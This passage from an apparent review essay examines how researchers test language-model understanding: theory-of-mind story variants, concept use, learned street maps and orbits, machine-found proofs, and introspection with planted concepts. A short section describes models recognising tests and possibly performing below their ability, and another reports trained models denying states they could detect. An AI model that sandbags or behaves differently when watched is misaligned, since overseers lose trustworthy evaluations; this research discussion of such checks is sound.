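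Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, all with a simple, regular structure. They accept that a very abstract template could still explain the model's answers, and that the model may have belief-specific mechanisms they didn't find.

### What a pass across the variants would establish

A good set of variants would include a written counterpart of the goggles test. An experimenter could invent a fabric called veltrin, which looks like white canvas from a distance but is transparent to anyone standing behind it. No model has read about how people behave behind veltrin. The table shows where each process predicts that Sally will look when veltrin and some other changes are added to her story.

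| What happens to Sally's marble | Tracks what Sally believes | Matches the plot | Tracks where Sally last saw the marble |
|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves, and Anne moves it to the box | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| She stands behind a veltrin screen while Anne moves it | Box | Basket | Box |
| She leaves, Anne moves it, and a friend she trusts tells her | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Anne disguises it as a sweet, then puts it in the box in front of her | Basket | Basket | Box |

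Apperly and Butterfill's limited system should fail on cases like the one in the last row, where Sally has seen the marble go into the box but doesn't know it was the marble.

A model that got all four right, over many stories with new plots and objects, would have passed tests that both rival processes fail. We could reasonably expect it to get further stories of these kinds right, and say that its answers depend on what a character has had the chance to find out. Someone could still propose a rule that covers sight, testimony and disguise together. That rule would be close to a theory of what people believe, and its defender would have to name a story on which the rule and the theory give different answers.

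Passing this test would not show that a model can work out intentions or desires, or use what it knows about Sally without being asked. The veltrin story also tests less than the goggles do, because the ape has to draw on its own experience of seeing, while the model only has to apply a fact stated in the story.

Passing a theory of mind test would not mean the same thing for a model as it does for a child. Ullman warned in 2023 that this would hold even if models came to match people on difficult variants. Millière and Buckner explain that psychologists have other reasons to think people have a distinct capacity for understanding minds. It appears early in life, applies specifically to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. Because of this other evidence, a child's right answer about Sally is a sign of that capacity. For a model, researchers would have to find out separately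 whether success on these stories varies with success at persuading, cooperating and explaining, or with skill at keeping track of any complicated text.

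## Tests of understanding on new problems and self-reports

Researchers have also tested whether a language model's right answers are a sign of wider abilities, as a child's usually are. The tests have used poems, street maps, physics, unsolved mathematics and the models' reports about themselves.

### Explaining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It explained the scheme correctly but then failed to write in it, supplying words that didn't rhyme, although it seemed to recognise afterwards that they didn't. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades. The explanation would have been good evidence of understanding from a person, but a model may simply have reproduced one of the many explanations in its training text.

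Their argument also applies to exams:

1. An exam contains only a few of the countless possible questions about a concept.
2. This is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
3. Examiners can therefore choose questions that expose every common misunderstanding.
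4. A language model may misunderstand the concept in some way that no person does, and still answer all of those questions correctly.
5. So an exam made for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands in human ways.

In their formal version, an interpretation f labels every possible example as fitting the concept or not, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a good exam for people if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

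f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

This makes the earlier complaint about GPT-4's bar exam score more precise, but the last step of the argument is too strong. An exam is valid for a model if any misunderstanding the model might have would make it fail, whether or not people share that misunderstanding. A model that counted letters instead of syllables would misunderstand haikus in a very unusual way, but testing it on a few real haikus would reveal the mistake.

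Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
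| Write an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The 0.55 is twice the share of wrong answers. The researchers doubled the share so that guessing, which would be right half the time on that task, would score 1.

The correct definitions provided almost no evidence of understanding. If a system that understands a concept always defines it correctly, and one that only repeats textbook wording does so 94% of the time, a correct definition favours understanding by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. The experiment's useful evidence therefore comes mainly from the failures.

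Those failures are hard to interpret, mainly because the researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report human error rates. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also disagree with the experts who judged whether posts from an internet forum showed it. GPT-4o's rhyming mistake may also be a failure of performance, since the model could apparently tell that the words didn't rhyme.

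Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a harder exam, which required correct answers about examples as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it were only slightly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But this is a strict standard, because a model that gets 90% of such questions right would meet it only about 35% of the time.

Their second method needs no human judges. A model that has answered a question correctly writes related questions, answers them, and then marks its own answers in a separate conversation. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then rejected the answer. The average failure rate, again multiplied by two, was 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound, but it can exceed the rate of wrong answers because the model can also make mistakes in marking. A model that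 makes independent mistakes in 10% of its answers and 10% of its marking would reject 18% of its own answers.

The results also varied with the measure. When models had to produce an example of a concept and later say whether it fit the concept, GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini's was only 0.03, but o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the self-marking test. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. The most useful next step would be to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

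### Finding a way round Manhattan

A model might use a concept correctly in familiar cases without having learned the structure behind them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using models they trained from scratch on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of turns, and the models never saw a map. They could have worked out the street layout and tracked the taxi's position, or learned which turns tend to follow which.

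One model was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. A program could play Connect 4 by choosing columns at random, without any information about the state of the board. If the board had seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play continued until it was full, the program's moves would be legal in more than 99% of positions.

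Vafa and colleagues based a harder test on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. Two states are different only if some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. A model that knows where the taxi is should therefore meet two requirements:

- After two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, it should allow the same continuations.
- After routes to different intersections, it should allow at least some different ones.

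A perfect map would score 1 on the first requirement, but the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. The table shows how often the whole route was still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
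| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it included impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same random-walk model and found a good map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's current location from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy on new journeys. To test whether the model used this information, they changed its activations to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the right move from that intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the change, and did so only 8% of the time after random changes.

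The model made errors because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can replace it. This happened most often on long journeys when the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes of the kind used for the first requirement. The model located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the success rate on journeys with detours from 63% to 72%.

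The shortest-route model had no comparable map, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only about 13% of its intersections. The detour test therefore ranked the models correctly, but it was a mistake to infer from the random-walk model's errors that its map was incoherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) partly addresses this problem by using journeys that don't require longer planning than those in training, so a planning failure is less likely to be mistaken for a bad map.

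### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly.

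They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. A model that had already learned about masses and distances should find this easy, because

force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) ÷ distance²

The network did badly. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. The same procedure recovered the true law from a simple program that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

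The difficulty arose partly because the researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network had learned only a rough map of space. They trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make the models more robust. Models that could use 100 past positions developed precise representations of the ellipse's dimensions, as Kepler might have, while models limited to two developed precise representations of the force.

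The Kepler-like models also predicted orbits better. So a model that lacks Newton's law may still have learned a real structure, and a test for one structure can't detect another that the experimenter hasn't thought of. Liu and colleagues could read these quantities from the activations, but they didn't show that the models used them.

These networks were trained on a single kind of data, which limits what we can conclude from them about general-purpose models. Both of Vafa's teams also ran small tests on general-purpose models. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it accepted the same further statements after equivalent sets of clues, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's path with ten of its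 450 force values and had to predict the rest. Most of their predictions were poor.

The models in the orbit test could presumably have stated Newton's law, but they may not have recognised that it was relevant, because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Their failure may therefore not be another case of Potemkin understanding. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so the results do not measure what current models have learned. They still show that accurate prediction is compatible with several different structures.

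### Proofs of open problems

If a model proves something that nobody had proved before, it can't have retrieved a stored proof. A proof checker such as Lean rules out proofs that merely sound right, because it accepts a proof, written as code, only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps.

One case from 2026 concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find out whether a set of conditions can all hold together. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n letters, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method takes exponential time in the worst case, growing at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero.

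Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The company reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own AI-generated refutation ten days later. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many earlier results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis, so a model that merely repeated the prevailing view would have defended it.

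The human contribution is less clear for a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the proof still shows some ability to develop an idea into a complete proof, but it is weaker evidence that the agents can come up with a new idea themselves.

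A proof could also come from search rather than reasoning. Eighty-eight hours of work by 10,000 agents is about 100 years of work by one, but blind search on that scale would not be enough to find a long proof. If a proof had 200 steps with ten plausible options at each, there would be 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. If every agent tried a million sequences a second for the full 88 hours, together they would get through about 3 × 10¹⁵. To succeed, the agents must reject nearly all unpromising approaches without trying them. When mathematicians do this, they call it judgement. A sceptic can still argue that the skill is confined to mathematics, or that it belongs to the whole collection of agents and not to any one model.

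Failed attempts also matter, though companies have little reason to publicise them. Feng and colleagues' agent solved only five of the 700 Erdős conjectures it tried. We can learn little from a single proof about how reliably a model reasons, although a low success rate doesn't make the proof weak evidence of reasoning.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, similarly describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*,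 describes what machines now produce as the residue of mathematical work rather than its product.

This argument is about what mathematics is for, and it would hold even if the models understood their proofs perfectly, because a proof can reflect deep understanding in whoever found it and still teach its readers very little. But the distinction between solving and understanding suggests a way to test a model. After it has found a proof, experimenters could remove one of the assumptions and ask which step now fails, or ask it to use the central idea on a different problem. A model should do well at this if it understood why its proof worked, but would have no particular advantage if it had only found a sequence of steps that Lean accepts.

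### Noticing a planted concept

The gaming problem is especially serious for a model's reports about its own internal states, which are easy to imitate and hard to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with both problems by planting the state:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a pattern for dust.
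2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may plant thoughts in its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to the model's activations while it answers. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count how often the model notices and names the planted concept, and how often it reports one that isn't there.

The experimenter knows the correct report on every trial, and the model could not have learned from human writing which word to name. For a trial to count as a success, the model also had to say that it noticed something before it mentioned the word. Otherwise it might have inferred the concept by reading its own reply.

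At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, which would make a "yes" at least six or seven times as likely when a concept is present as when none is. A "no" is very weak evidence that no concept was planted, because the model also says "no" on most trials with a planted concept. In one of these, Lindsey planted the concept of the ocean, and the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm".

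Those ratios concern whether a concept was present on a given trial, not whether the model was monitoring its own states. Other processes could produce the same reports. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Nothing planted | Concept planted | Prompt makes the model's state unusual, nothing planted | Concept planted, unrelated question whose answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
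| It detects changes made to its activations | No | Yes | No | No |
| It detects anything unusual | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The planted concept pushes it towards "yes" | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Lindsey ran the test in the last column on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. Smaller models may respond differently. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that planting a concept biases small open models towards "yes", and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) lists this bias among the main problems with the method.

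In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added the condition in the fourth column, which uses a prompt to push a model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported a planted thought even though the instructions had explained the difference. This suggests that those models detect that something is odd, rather than that someone has altered their activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Opus 4.1, the Claude model that Lindsey used, so both explanations in the top rows remain open for that model.

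They also argue that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would be accurate without representing any such facts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change can itself be introspection, provided that the report depends on the change, uses information from inside the model, and doesn't just translate the change into an answer. Much of this dispute is about what counts as introspection, so a higher hit rate can't settle it.

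Findings about mechanism help more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the reports in the open model Gemma 3 27B to two stages. In the first, some internal features respond to the planted pattern and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". In the second, largely separate mechanisms in later layers produce the concept's name. This fits *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), where models from the Qwen and Llama families gave no false alarms in 80 control trials but often detected a planted concept and then named the wrong one. A model may therefore be able to detect a planted concept without being able to identify it.

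The low hit rates may partly reflect training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to notice a planted concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it gave no false alarms but missed most of the planted concepts. When the researchers removed a pattern of activations that leads the model to refuse requests, its hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. So the trained model had often denied noticing concepts that it could detect, which makes its denials even less informative.

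Results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and added a second pattern that makes them more likely to report planted thoughts. With one prompt, reports rose from zero to 80% of trials, and the model correctly reported the concept as a thought in 38.7%. With another prompt, the same addition mostly produced false alarms, which reached 83%. A hit rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate for the same prompt.

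### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Claude recognised a test when it summarised its reasoning about an altered story and called the story "a classic false belief task". This is a small problem when a model passes a test of ability, because recognising the test doesn't let it find a proof that is beyond its ability. It is a bigger problem when a model fails, because the model could have performed below its ability. It matters most when the test is meant to show how a model usually behaves, such as whether it is honest with users. Researchers can check for this effect by giving the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as an ordinary request, and comparing the results.

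### How well each test excludes shortcuts

| Test | Shortcut it guards against | Explanation it leaves open | Most informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a defined concept | Repeating a definition | The task is hard even for those who understand the concept | Failure where people succeed |
| Detours in Manhattan | Recalling familiar routes | The model has a map but loses its place | Success despite many detours |
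| New proofs | Recalling an answer or imitating a proof | The skill is confined to mathematics | A checked proof |
| Planted concepts | Imitating human reports | The model detects anything unusual | A correct report, with few false alarms |

New proofs are the best evidence for distinguishing the capacity from shortcuts, because the known shortcuts would almost never produce a proof that passes checking. But failing to produce one is the weakest evidence that a model lacks the capacity, since most people who reason well have never settled a famous conjecture.

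The detour test correctly distinguished a model that had a map from one that didn't, and researchers could confirm this by looking inside the models. But it is much harder to specify the structure a general-purpose model should have learned.

Tests with planted concepts rule out imitation nearly as well as tests with proofs do, but in the open models that Singh and colleagues tested, they did not distinguish self-monitoring from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The Potemkin experiment is currently the weakest of the four because it lacks human scores, which would show how often people who understand a concept fail the same tasks.
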